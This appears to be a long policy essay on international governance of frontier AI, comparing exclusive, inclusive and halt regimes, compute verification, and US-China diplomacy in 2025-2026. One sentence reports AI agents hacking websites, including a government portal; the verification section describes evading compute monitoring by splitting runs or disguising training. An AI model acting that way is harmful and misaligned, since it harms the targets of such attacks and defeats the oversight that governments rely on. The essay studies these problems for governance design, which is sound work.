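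In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland began to withdraw from the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines. All five border Russia, and they argued that they could not safely give up a weapon that Russia was using freely. Their withdrawal matters more than their share of the membership, about 3 per cent, suggests. A state that does not expect an invasion can easily keep the ban, so the convention's stability depends mostly on the members most tempted to leave. Norway also borders Russia but chose to stay, so the danger did not make withdrawal unavoidable.

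The withdrawal rules probably made the convention easier to join but less stable. A member can withdraw on six months' notice, though the withdrawal does not take effect while that member is at war. A treaty with no right to withdraw might have been more stable if the same governments had joined, but the more cautious ones might have stayed out.

The convention lasted more than 25 years before any member left, and the mines its members destroyed will not injure anyone, so the withdrawals do not show that bypassing the great powers was a mistake. They do show that a state outside a treaty can weaken it by making its members afraid. An AI treaty without A and B would face this danger too, and would protect its members less, because a catastrophe that began in A could kill people everywhere.

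### Estimating feasibility from precedents

The probabilities in the invented case so far have been made up, but researchers sometimes estimate a proposal's feasibility by comparing it with past events. The energy researchers Jessica Jewell and Aleh Cherp have developed this approach for climate policy. They ask exactly what someone would have to do, when and where, and whether those who would bear the burdens are able to bear them. They then look for similar changes in the past.

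In *Historical Precedents and Feasibility of Rapid Coal and Gas Decline Required for the 1.5°C Target* (2021), Vinichenko, Cherp and Jewell collected 147 cases from 105 countries and regions between 1960 and 2018 in which the use of a fossil fuel fell quickly or a government pledged that it would. They compared 43 cases from larger energy systems with scenarios for limiting global warming to 1.5°C. In half of these scenarios, coal use in Asia fell faster than in any of the 43 cases. The other scenarios had precedents, but only in cases where countries replaced oil with coal, gas or nuclear power because they feared for their energy supplies.

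This is good evidence that such a rapid decline would be difficult, but not that it is impossible. The record reflects what governments wanted as well as what they could do, and the replacement of oil suggests that they can move much faster when they feel threatened. If no country has ever closed its coal plants at a certain speed, the reason may be that none could or that none tried. This difference may not matter much for a forecast, but it matters a great deal if A cites the absence of precedents to show that it cannot join an inclusive regime.

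Successful precedents can mislead too. In *Prospects for Powering Past Coal* (2019), Jewell and colleagues studied an alliance of governments that had promised to phase out coal power. The members were richer than the major coal users, burned less coal and had older power stations. The early closures they had promised would save 1.6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, about 1/150 of what the world's existing coal plants were on course to emit. Their membership was therefore weak evidence that China or India would join.

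The method becomes much weaker when there are few precedents. Suppose every past attempt at some kind of treaty has failed. The table shows how high each attempt's chance of success could have been before this run of failures became surprising (less than 5 per cent likely). It assumes the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed.

| Attempts, all failed | Highest chance of success still compatible with the record |
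|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 40 | 7% |

Forty failures would be strong evidence that the next attempt will probably fail too, but three would be very weak evidence. If nobody has made a serious attempt, the record contains no evidence of how one would go.

Nobody has yet tried to set up an inclusive regime for frontier AI, so researchers would have to judge its feasibility by comparing AI with other technologies. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, and the plan failed because the Soviet Union would not accept it. But almost every state, including all the great powers, belongs to the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets common standards for air travel. Someone who compares frontier AI to nuclear weapons will think an inclusive regime much less feasible than someone who compares it to aircraft. Neither comparison is obviously right,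 so an honest estimate would cover a wide range. Carey notes that people are especially likely to argue about feasibility when a proposed change is unprecedented, which is also when precedents help least.

### What people once called impossible

Lawford-Smith begins her account of feasibility with slavery and the subordination of women. People could once have asked whether emancipation or equal rights for women were feasible, and we now know that they were, although serious inequalities remain. She then asks the same question about abolishing factory farming and nuclear weapons, which we can answer only with more or less educated guesses.

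Political opposition can collapse quickly. In 1791 the British House of Commons rejected a bill to abolish the slave trade by 163 votes to 88. In 1807 it voted for abolition by 283 to 16. In Switzerland, where only men could vote in national referendums, about two-thirds of voters rejected women's suffrage in 1959, and about two-thirds accepted it in 1971. The Swiss case is especially relevant to an exclusive AI regime because an exclusive group voted to share its power with the people it had excluded.

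The success of abolition and women's suffrage doesn't show that people are usually wrong when they call something infeasible. We remember these cases because the reformers won, and we are less likely to remember the thousands of schemes that people rightly dismissed as hopeless. Optimism can also be disastrous. Southwood cites the failed Marxist experiments of the twentieth century as a warning against ignoring the limits set by institutions and human motivation.

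We still have a reason to distrust judgements of infeasibility in particular. People who wrongly think a reform is feasible may try it and discover their mistake, but those who wrongly think it is infeasible may never try it, so nothing corrects them. Southwood similarly argues that such errors tend to last because people stop deliberating about the option. We should be even more suspicious when the people making the judgement benefit from it, as slave owners did and as A would.

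The obstacle determines how much less confident we should be. The main obstacle to abolishing the slave trade was that powerful people did not want to abolish it, and this changed. History gives us much less reason to doubt a claim that some inspection method would violate the laws of physics. Past reforms should therefore make C more sceptical when A says "never" than when an engineer says "impossible".

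But it does not show how long C will have to wait. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, 78 years before Switzerland did so nationally. The men of the Swiss canton of Appenzell Innerrhoden kept women out of cantonal votes until 1990, when the country's highest court overruled them. If a dangerous AI system might appear within ten years, C cannot plan on A changing its mind in time.

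## What stands in the way of each AI governance option

In the invented case, A and B's refusal was the only obstacle to an inclusive AI regime, because the inspectors, money and technology were already available. Real proposals also face technical limits and costs. These are worth separating from refusals, because a government that refuses can change its mind, while a missing inspection method limits what even willing states can do.

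### Three real proposals

The draft treaty for a worldwide halt, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, comes from four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that works on the risks of superintelligent AI. Under the treaty, states would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations (FLOP) and would have to approve and monitor any run above 10^22. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times the 10^24 limit. States would also restrict research into better training methods, and nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

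The MIRI researchers think their draft agreement would be "technically sufficient" to prevent superintelligence if states adopted it now, but that the political will "does not exist today". They wrote that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree. They expect leaders to act once they understand the danger, and in the meantime they recommend less demanding steps that build trust and make AI projects more transparent. The draft places the same prohibitions on every state but gives some states more say than others. The United States and China would be the first members of its executive council, which could later admit other states with power over AI, so C might have to obey rules it had no vote on.

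Haydn Belfield's 2025 proposal for governing frontier AI comes close to an exclusive regime. Ansari (2026) explains in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that it has four parts. Two of them, domestic regulation and an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, could suit any regime. The other two are an agreement on advanced chips modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and an American-led partnership of allied governments and companies to develop frontier AI, and these would divide states into insiders and outsiders. Belfield considers American export controls on chips "mostly successful" and sees them as the start of a non-proliferation regime, but admits that the new institutions might take "years or decades" to build. China would presumably be outside the partnership, so this regime would exclude one of the two leading AI powers as well as states like C.

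*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a milder version, Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace". Its members would regulate their own frontier AI, share the benefits widely and deny chips and other essential supplies to states that didn't join. An outsider could presumably get chips by joining. Hatz reports criticism that clubs of technologically advanced states still risk creating a hierarchy of states, as the nuclear regime did.

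One candidate for an inclusive regime is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). They include Russia, Brazil and Venezuela, as well as ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026).

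Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared WAICO's proposed design with 14 other AI governance bodies and documents. They found that any sovereign state could join, whatever its values or type of government. But in June, a month before the signing, they gave WAICO only one point out of five for having a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. Nobody had yet settled who would pay for it or who would make its decisions. Since the signing, it has had a founding agreement and a list of members.

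WAICO has open membership, but its stated aims of cooperation, development and making AI "beneficial, safe and fair" do not include any limit on frontier AI. To reduce the risk of catastrophe, an inclusive regime would need both open membership and common rules that inspectors could enforce.

### What inspectors can check

Ansari reviewed 20 ways of governing AI through chips and data centres and rated how close each is to working. Some are usable now, some need only engineering work, some need years of research and a few are speculative. Those most necessary for a treaty are mostly the least ready.

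| Task | Usable now | Still needs research |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the chips | Physical inspections, power monitoring, customs data | Location devices that resist tampering |
| Seeing what the chips are doing | Cloud companies' records, software that recognises AI training | Meters on the chip that count its calculations |
| Checking how a developer trained a model | Inspectors on site | Cryptographic proof of training |
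| Stopping a violation | Export controls, closing cloud accounts | Off-switches built into chips |

In proof of training, a developer would save snapshots of a model as it learns, and inspectors would rerun some of the steps between them to check that each snapshot leads to the next. The existing methods are not yet provably secure, and nobody has a version that could handle frontier training at an acceptable cost. Nvidia's H100 can already certify what it is running, but not when many chips work on the same job, as hundreds or thousands do in frontier training.

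Methods that work on a cooperative company may also fail against one that cheats. Software can recognise AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic with 95 per cent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it on developers who disguise their work. Developers could also cheat by splitting the work up. The language model BLOOM took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train, so the MIRI draft would have required approval for it. In theory, a developer could present a run of that size as about 60 separate runs, each slightly under 10^22 FLOP, and none of them would need approval.

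The MIRI researchers' draft treaty does not depend on the missing devices, so Ansari's ratings need not contradict their claim that it could work today. The treaty would bring AI chips into known facilities and give inspectors continuing physical access to them. Intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers would help find secret projects. Ansari agrees that physical inspection is possible now, although it requires many staff and cannot cover everything all the time.

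A treaty in 2027 therefore does not depend on the missing technology, but without it the treaty could not reliably catch cheats unless foreigners were allowed into data centres. A government that would accept a sealed meter on its chips may refuse to admit a rival's inspectors, so the technical limit and the refusals are hard to separate in practice.

How secure the devices have to be depends on who might attack them. A company trying to avoid fees will mostly look for software flaws, which engineers already know how to guard against. A state has laboratories that can cut open a chip and rewire it, but it could not afford to do this to thousands of chips one by one, so it would do better to plant a secret weakness at the factory. Ansari argues that a treaty only needs chips on which tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find, which is roughly how the IAEA works. To meet that standard,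 engineers would have to build prototypes, let experts attack them, and make them work across whole clusters. Ansari wants governments to pay for this research and to agree on shared chip registries in the meantime.

### Technology with a deadline

The technical problem could be solved or get worse with time. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop on-chip devices, and that it would take another four years for enough of these chips to be in use. If the companies started in January 2027, the devices would become widespread between mid-2032 and early 2035.

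But governments can insist on such devices only while a few companies make nearly all the advanced chips. Ansari's pessimistic estimate is that this leverage will fade by about 2032, and the optimistic estimate is about 2036. Even the fastest research programme would finish too late or barely in time if the leverage fades by 2032, though even the slowest would finish with a year to spare if it lasts until 2036. So a state that delays the research by three years may turn a temporary constraint into a lasting one.

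Better training methods also make any fixed limit less useful. According to the MIRI researchers, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. After five years at that rate, a model that now takes 10^24 FLOP to train would take about 4 × 10^21, which is below the level at which their draft begins monitoring. They therefore want to restrict research as well as training.

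An exclusive regime has this problem too, and may have it worse. Its members would keep improving their methods, so anyone who copied them could build a dangerous system with fewer and fewer chips. Secrecy might not prevent the copying. Hatz cites Toby Ord's study of the Manhattan Project, which Soviet spies penetrated despite its strict security. Ord argues that the key ideas behind powerful AI would leak in the same way.

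Members of the exclusive regime would also have to find secret projects in countries that had no reason to help them. The IAEA operates with the consent of the states it inspects, and an excluded state might not give it. Start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on computers spread across continents and connected by the ordinary internet. These models are far from the frontier, but if the approach keeps improving, there may be no large data centre for a satellite to spot. Inspectors who cannot find hidden training in a willing country are unlikely to find it in an unwilling one, so the limits of verification are an objection to the exclusive regime as well as to its rivals.

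The exclusive regime has one technical advantage. Its members can keep developing frontier AI, so they do not need to check that other members have stopped. They would only have to check one another's compliance with whatever safety rules they adopted.

### Who would bear the costs

The MIRI researchers acknowledge that under a halt the world would give up useful AI systems, the industry and financial markets would lose money, and the United States would give up its lead. They also acknowledge that inspections might expose secrets and that governments could abuse their new surveillance powers. They think a halt is still worthwhile because they consider even a 10 per cent chance of extinction unacceptable.

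Most of these costs fall on the world as a whole, but if the United States lost its lead, other states would gain the relative power it lost. An American president has reason to count that loss as a cost, but someone comparing regimes on behalf of every state has no reason to count the loss and ignore the gains. A defender of the exclusive regime should also not count the lead twice, once as a transition cost and again as the reason the United States will not join.

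An inclusive regime that allowed frontier development under common rules would keep more of the benefits than a halt. But it would need inspectors in every state with a serious programme, and each of those states would reveal its secrets to more rivals. The exclusive regime burdens its members less, partly because it shifts burdens to outsiders, who would lose the chance to develop frontier AI and have no say in how the members used it. It can also backfire. Ansari cites a model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict export controls lead the rival state to develop its own technology faster.

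### What the United States has said and done

The United States has repeatedly rejected global AI governance. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States opposed centralised control of AI by international bodies. On 13 September 2026 a reporter asked President Trump whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. He replied that the United States was ahead of China and "frankly, I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins", as Superville and Tang (2026) reported in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. He added that "we can put guardrails" but gave no details, and he blamed "negative forces" for the warnings about AI.

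Trump met Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, in Washington on 25 September. CBS News' headline was *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, Mills (2026) reported more modestly that the two sides would continue a dialogue and discuss a way of notifying each other about AI incidents. On regulation, Trump said he would "leave it exactly where it is".

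Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reports that by 9 November Trump was saying "I don't mind guardrails". 凤凰网's *特朗普称AI风险可控 不介意设监管护栏但不愿落后中国* (2026), a Chinese account of the same interview, adds that he offered to work with the Democrats on safeguards, as long as these did not leave the United States a distant second to China.

Ten days later, at a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen, he told other leaders that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. But he added that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation" and "we won't allow that to happen", as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026). The headline of Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) has "robust" in place of "globalist". A government that opposes globalist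 regulation might still accept strict rules in a treaty with China alone, whereas opposing robust regulation would mean rejecting strict rules of any kind.

On the same day, Trump and Xi agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On 20 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave an example in an interview quoted in Faisal's *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (2026), saying that advanced AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". He presented this as separate from US-China competition. Udinmwen noted that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

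American actions were less conciliatory. The United States tightened its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China just before the summit, BigGo Finance reported. Business Standard reported a move to stop several other countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to such chips. These measures are consistent with a policy of staying ahead, but the United States could also be planning to trade them for something better, and the announcement alone isn't enough to tell which.

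### China, the UN and the states outside

China is publicly more open to international rules. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that in Shenzhen, Xi called for AI to remain under human control. He had said the same in Washington in September. China also hosts WAICO, and its foreign minister signed the founding agreement.

This is weak evidence that China would accept limits on its own frontier AI. A state that is behind can expect to gain from rules that slow the leader, and almost any government could endorse the aim of keeping AI under human control. Guey and colleagues scored the founding documents of fifteen bodies by their emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness, minus their emphasis on rights and safety. The proposed WAICO tied for the highest score, +2, and the European Union's AI Act had the lowest, −2. WAICO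 would mainly widen access to AI, which is valuable to poorer countries but does not show that China would stop a dangerous project at home.

The UN has created a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance. Both are open to all states, and Guey and colleagues gave them three points out of five for their machinery, more than WAICO had in June. But the panel only assesses evidence and the dialogue only hosts discussions, so neither can bind anyone. In *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Natorski (2025) found that up to mid-2025 international commitments on AI were generally non-binding "soft law", and that states kept the final say even where companies and charities took part. Only a few states were continuously active in the most important initiatives. Governments have therefore shown that they can meet and publish principles together,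 but not yet that they will let an international body restrict them.

States like C can also refuse, an obstacle that defenders of the exclusive regime tend to overlook. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist devices that would let a foreign government switch their computers off. Some already worry about American dominance and "AI protectionism". A proposal to require a majority of a group of governments to approve training licences might reassure these countries, but nobody has designed such a system in detail.

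Countries that don't join a halt could also undermine it. The MIRI researchers estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years. The researchers think the two powers could get nearly every other country to join by offering security and access to AI for permitted uses, and by imposing sanctions where that failed.

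### Which refusals might yield

Southwood and Goodin distinguish three kinds of refuser, which help to sort these positions. Pragmatic refusers expect to lose from an agreement, political refusers will not work with a partner the agreement needs, and principled refusers object because of their values. Governments usually have mixed motives, so classifying one means judging which motive matters most.

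The American refusal looks mainly pragmatic. Trump says that the United States is winning and that regulation would "stifle" the technology, and both reasons concern what the country would lose. The word "globalist" also suggests a principled objection to international authority, but an absolute objection would be hard to reconcile with Trump's agreement to guardrails with China. An objection only to large international bodies would still be an obstacle to WAICO or a UN treaty, but not to an agreement that began with two states and later admitted others.

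Trump has stated two different goals for the United States in AI. In September he wanted to keep the lead, which no regime with equal rules can guarantee. In November he wanted to avoid ending up a distant second, and a treaty could achieve that if it restricted China just as much and had inspections good enough to prove it. Better verification might be enough to change American policy if the November goal governs it. If the governing goal is to keep the lead, the United States would need a reason to prefer safety, or some large benefit in exchange for giving up the lead.

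There is some evidence that incentives would overcome the refusal, but it is slight. Between September and November, American policy moved towards a channel for discussing safety, minimum guardrails and a rule about military AI. None of these required the United States to slow down or admit an inspector, so they are little guide to what it would do if an agreement required major concessions. The November summit also dealt with about $60 billion of tariff reductions, so the two governments do bargain over several issues at once, but neither is known to have offered limits on AI in exchange for something else.

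The United States and China are also politically unwilling to make an agreement, since each doubts that the other would keep its word. The MIRI researchers predict that each would assume the other was hiding chips. But the two countries are still willing to deal with each other, as their leaders' three summits in 2026 show. Their unwillingness to make an agreement should weaken if inspections improve.

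China has shown that it would join bodies without binding limits, and its reasons for avoiding binding ones are probably pragmatic. Goldstein and Salib plausibly assume that China would never accept permanent second place. If so, it would firmly refuse to join the American-led regime that Belfield describes, but it would not necessarily refuse equal rules. The excluded states have a pragmatic objection, that they would lose access to frontier AI, and a principled one about sovereignty. Sharing the benefits could answer the pragmatic objection. Answering the principled one might require giving these states a share in making the rules, which an exclusive regime by definition does not offer.

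Domestic politics limits what any American president can promise, since the Senate has to approve a formal treaty. Superville and Tang report that AI has become a major election issue and that many communities are trying to block data centres. People in both parties complain about lost farmland, water supplies and electricity bills. This opposition could make restrictions on the industry more popular, although voters angry about electricity bills may not care about a treaty with China.

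### The case that refusal is well grounded

A government may refuse because it has correctly understood its situation. Dasdan argues in *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2026) that AI development can have the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two sides, A and B, does better by competing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither competed. Some made-up figures illustrate this by giving the value to A of each combination of choices. B's values are the same with the roles reversed.

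| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 8 | 0 |
| A races | 10 | 3 |

If B holds back, A gets 10 by racing and 8 by holding back. If B races, A gets 3 by racing and 0 by holding back. So A races whatever B does. B reasons the same way, and they end up with 3 each, when they could have had 8 each by both holding back. Neither acts out of malice or stupidity, and a new government in A would face the same incentives.

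Dasdan also compares AI with earlier cases of arms control and finds it less favourable to coordination on most of eight dimensions. On an index of how severe coordination problems are, governing transformative AI scores worse than climate change or nuclear weapons. Dasdan calls the index heuristic, and it depends on the scores one researcher gave each case. A computer has checked the proofs, but they show only what follows if governments' interests have this structure, which the index cannot establish.

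Refusing to sign first has some historical support. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, whose study Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American plan for atomic energy, because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The NPT became possible only later, when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more states from getting the bomb. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that a broad agreement on AI is likely until the major powers share a similar interest in restraint. On this view, the United States and China are both right to be wary now, and it would be naive to ask either to sign first.

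Fear of cheating is also reasonable because the threat of retaliation may not deter a state from secretly building superintelligence. When rivals deal with each other year after year, each can punish the other for breaking an agreement, which often makes it worthwhile to comply. But a state that secretly built superintelligence might become too powerful for anyone to punish.

### The case that refusal is a policy

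The figures in the table are based on the assumption that racing alone is the best result for A. The MIRI researchers would deny this, because they think nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence, not even whoever builds it first. Suppose that A comes to agree and values racing alone at 6 instead of 10. A now prefers to hold back as long as B does, though it still has to worry that B will cheat. With these figures, A should hold back if it is more than 60 per cent confident that B will, and good inspections could provide that confidence.

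A's best choice has changed only because its belief about the danger has changed, while its technology, its rival and the treaty are the same. Penalties could have a similar effect. If other states could use them to lower the value to A of racing alone from 10 to 7, A would do better with mutual restraint, which is worth 8. So even when rivalry makes it reasonable to refuse, the refusal depends on beliefs, inspections and penalties that people can change.

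American AI policy has changed quickly. In October 2023 an executive order required AI developers to report their largest training runs to the government, and in January 2025 the next administration revoked it. Trump's own position shifted within two months in 2026. Current policy is therefore a poor basis for predicting what the United States will refuse in 2030, but its promises are equally unreliable.

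Crises can also make governments consider proposals that they would normally dismiss. Zaidi and Dafoe, whom Hatz also reviews, found that between 1944 and 1951 influential people seriously discussed handing all dangerous nuclear work to an international organisation. The effort failed, so this is evidence only that governments will consider such proposals, not that they will agree to them. AI may already be producing smaller shocks. According to Hürriyet Daily News, OpenAI's agents hacked into websites in 2026, including an Australian government portal, and other companies then reported similar incidents. Such incidents threaten both the United States and China, which gives both a reason to want more than a channel for discussing them.

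Both cases seem partly right. A government has good evidence for fearing cheating, given the present state of verification, but the wish to stay ahead is a choice about what to value. The available evidence does not show that either refusal is robust.

### The obstacles side by side

| | Exclusive regime | Inclusive regime | Worldwide halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Technical limits** | Finding secret projects in states that have not agreed to inspections; control over chips may fade in the 2030s | Checking many states' training without exposing secrets; the best tools are probably five to eight years away | Finding existing chips and secret projects; possible now only with intrusive inspections |
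| **Main costs** | Outsiders lose access and a say; strict controls may speed up rival chip industries | Large inspectorate; some loss of secrets; leaders lose their advantage | Lost benefits of new AI; losses to industry; more surveillance; leaders lose their advantage |
| **Who refuses** | Excluded states (pragmatic and principled), including China if the regime is American-led | The United States (mainly pragmatic); China has not accepted binding limits | The United States and China (pragmatic and political) |
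| **Signs that refusal could yield** | Outsiders might accept shared benefits, but perhaps not permanent exclusion | Trump's openness to guardrails; 29 states have joined WAICO, which sets no limits on frontier AI | Small US-Chinese agreements in 2026, none of which slows development |
| **What would help most** | A route to membership and a share in making the rules | Tamper-evident chips and equal limits on the leading powers | Wider belief in the danger, and inspections that each side trusts |

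## How the rule for admitting alternatives changes the verdict

Whether the exclusive regime passes the comparative-benefit test depends on its comparison set, meaning the alternatives against which we judge it. Any rule for admitting alternatives to that set has to take a position on A and B's refusal. The accounts of feasibility suggest four such rules:

- *Likely adoption:* admit an alternative only if states are likely to adopt it.
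- *Success if tried:* admit it if it would probably work if the states it needs tried to set it up.
- *Robust refusal:* do the same, but leave it out if a state it needs would refuse whatever anyone offered or threatened.
- *Purpose:* decide which refusals to take as given by asking whom we are judging or advising.

Invented figures for the benefits to C illustrate how much the choice of rule matters. No agreement is worth 0, and that is the outcome if A and B do not try to set up a regime, or try and fail.

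| | Exclusive regime | Inclusive regime | Worldwide halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to C if it works | 40 | 70 | 60 |
| Chance it works if A and B try | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| Chance that they try | 50% | 5% | 2% |
| Chance that they adopt it and it works | 45% | 4% | 1% |
| Expected benefit if they try | 36 | 56 | 30 |
| Expected benefit, allowing for the chance that they won't | 18 | 2.8 | 0.6 |

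### Counting only what states will probably adopt

If "likely" means a chance of at least one in ten, the likely-adoption rule excludes the inclusive regime and the halt. The exclusive regime then only has to be better than no agreement, which it easily is.

The strongest argument for this rule rests on the purpose of judgements of legitimacy. Buchanan and Keohane think these judgements help states support the same institution for moral reasons, even though each would have preferred a different one. The basic reason to support an institution is that it provides benefits states cannot get otherwise. If A and B will not join anything better, C cannot get even 40 units without the exclusive regime.

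But the verdict depends heavily on where we put the threshold, because a small change in the forecast can move the inclusive regime above it. If the chance that A and B try the inclusive regime rose from 5 to 13 per cent, the regime's chance of adoption would rise to just over 10 per cent, and it would enter the comparison. The exclusive regime, which had passed easily, would then fail, because it has 40 units to the inclusive regime's 70.

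The rule also lets A and B strengthen their claim to rule over C just by becoming less cooperative. Suppose they start out 20 per cent likely to try the inclusive regime, which is enough for the rule to admit it as an alternative that counts against the exclusive regime. If their leaders then spend a year denouncing the inclusive regime and the chance falls to 5 per cent, the rule no longer admits it, and the exclusive regime passes.

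A remark by Buchanan and Keohane supports the opposite conclusion. They say that if an institution stays much less effective than it could be, the people in charge are either grossly incompetent or not seriously committed to the benefits they used to justify it. A and B justify their regime by its safety. If they could make it much safer by admitting C but refuse to, that is evidence against the regime.

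### Counting what would work if the necessary states tried

Under the success-if-tried rule, the inclusive regime enters the comparison because it has an 80 per cent chance of working. Its expected benefit is 56, against 36 for the exclusive regime, so the exclusive regime's legitimacy is in doubt. The halt is narrowly excluded because it has only an even chance of working, and the rule requires that an alternative would probably work. Even if we admitted it, its expected benefit of 30 would be too low to count against the exclusive regime.

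A and B could still win under this rule, but they would need evidence about the alternatives. They could show that the inclusive regime is no better than their own, either because it has only a 51 per cent chance of working, perhaps because inspectors could not cover fifty countries, or because it is worth only 45 units to C instead of 70. If "significantly" better means at least a quarter better, the inclusive regime would need a 64 per cent chance of working. The halt would need a more than 60 per cent chance of working to be any better than A and B's regime.

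C could also question the exclusive regime's 90 per cent chance of success, which assumes that excluded states mostly put up with their exclusion. If their secret projects lowered that chance to 60 per cent, the exclusive regime would be worth only 24, less than the halt.

The main objection to the success-if-tried rule is that it seems to condemn too many institutions. For example, a treaty might create an agency to inspect weapons factories. The same treaty without inspectors would cost less and expose fewer secrets, and it would work perfectly if every state tried to keep its promises, so the rule appears to condemn the agency. But the agency exists because some states will not keep their promises, and it would be absurd to condemn it because of their dishonesty.

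A defender of the rule can reply that "trying" means trying to set up an institution, not behaving perfectly ever afterwards. This answers the case of the inspectors, but it also matters whether people are appealing to their own unwillingness. A and B are, because they justify their regime by their own refusal, whereas the inspectors justify their work by other people's cheating.

The rule is also a poor guide for planning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Smith, who would benefit from a trip but is so nervous about flying that she would not board the plane if she bought a ticket. Philosophers disagree about whether Smith ought to buy the ticket, but a friend who knows all this would clearly waste money by buying it for her. C would risk the same mistake if it spent its whole diplomatic budget on a treaty that A and B will not sign.

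### Leaving out robust refusals

The robust-refusal rule gives the same verdict as the success-if-tried rule unless A or B would refuse under every incentive. We cannot tell from the figures in the table whether either would, because a government holding out for a better offer and one that would never give way might both have a 5 per cent chance of joining under present conditions.

C therefore has to judge how likely the refusal is to be robust. If C thinks the chance is 20 per cent, C could reduce the inclusive regime's expected benefit by a fifth, from 56 to about 45, which is still more than the exclusive regime's 36. The exclusive regime has the higher expected benefit only if the chance of a robust refusal is above about 36 per cent.

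It is fairer to ask A for evidence that nothing would change its mind than to ask C to show that the refusal was not robust, because A knows much more about its own government. If C had the burden of proof, A could protect its regime by never saying what would change its mind.

This rule has some appeal, because it seems odd to criticise an institution for being worse than one that no reward or threat could bring about. If B's refusal is robust, even a sincere and generous A cannot create the inclusive regime. But like the dispositional account, the rule has the drawback of giving fanatics a better excuse than people whom incentives could sway.

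### Letting the answer depend on the question

The purpose rule does not use the same comparison set for every question.

| Question | Refusals to take as given | Answer with the figures above |
|---|---|---|
| Can A and B defend their right to rule over C? | None | The inclusive regime counts against them, by 56 to 36 |
| What should A try to set up? | B's | It depends on how B would respond to an offer |
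| Which regime should C campaign for? | A's and B's | Probably the exclusive one, by 18 to 2.8 |

The regime belongs to both A and B, so if A defends it on their joint behalf, it is speaking for B too and has to justify both refusals. A might object that it should at least be able to cite B's refusal, but citing that refusal doesn't justify it.

B's refusal matters when A is deciding what to do. Suppose A cares about C's interests and has to commit to one regime at the outset. It should choose the inclusive one only if B is more than 64 per cent likely to join. Usually, though, A would not have to commit at the outset, since it would lose little by making B an offer first.

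The inclusive regime becomes the better bet for C if the chance that A and B try it rises above about 32 per cent, which is much higher than 5 per cent. But C's choice is less clear than this suggests, because comparing 18 with 2.8 assumes that the regime C does not support has no chance of adoption. If A and B will do much as they like whatever C says, C should ask how much difference its support would make. Suppose it would raise either regime's chance of adoption by two percentage points. C would gain 0.8 units by supporting the exclusive regime and 1.4 by supporting the inclusive one, so it should support the inclusive regime even though that regime will probably never exist.

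The most serious objection to the purpose rule is that it seems to give everyone a different standard. Buchanan and Keohane wanted states to share a public standard, because states that judge an institution by different standards will find it hard to coordinate their support. But A, C and a neutral state can all accept every row of the table, and the only row about legitimacy, the first, has the same answer whoever asks.

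A will probably try to change the subject from its right to rule to what C should realistically do. Even so, the purpose rule seems the best of the four. It allows forecasts for planning, where people need them, and does not let A and B gain a right to rule by being uncooperative.

### Why C may comply with a regime it does not accept

Suppose that A and B have set up the exclusive regime and it works, giving C 40 units. C could break the rules by building frontier AI in secret. This would bring it 5 more units if the regime survived, but there is a 30 per cent chance that its defiance would destroy the regime and leave everyone with no agreement. C can expect 31.5 units from defiance and 40 from compliance, so it should comply. It may also have a moral reason to comply, since defiance would also endanger people in many other countries.

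This does not show that A and B have a right to rule, because C's reasons to comply need not come from the regime's authority. Buchanan and Keohane point out that self-interest can even justify following rules without assessing each one. C's small ministry may have too few experts to check every limit on computing power, so C may serve its own interests better by obeying them all.

That reason would disappear if the chance that defiance would destroy the regime fell below about 11 per cent, because C would then expect to gain by building its own system. A legitimate regime would not depend on C's self-interest alone, so A and B would gain a more reliable partner by making their regime legitimate.

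Until they do, C can comply while stating publicly that it does not recognise the regime's authority. It can also ask for compensation and help other states plan a replacement.

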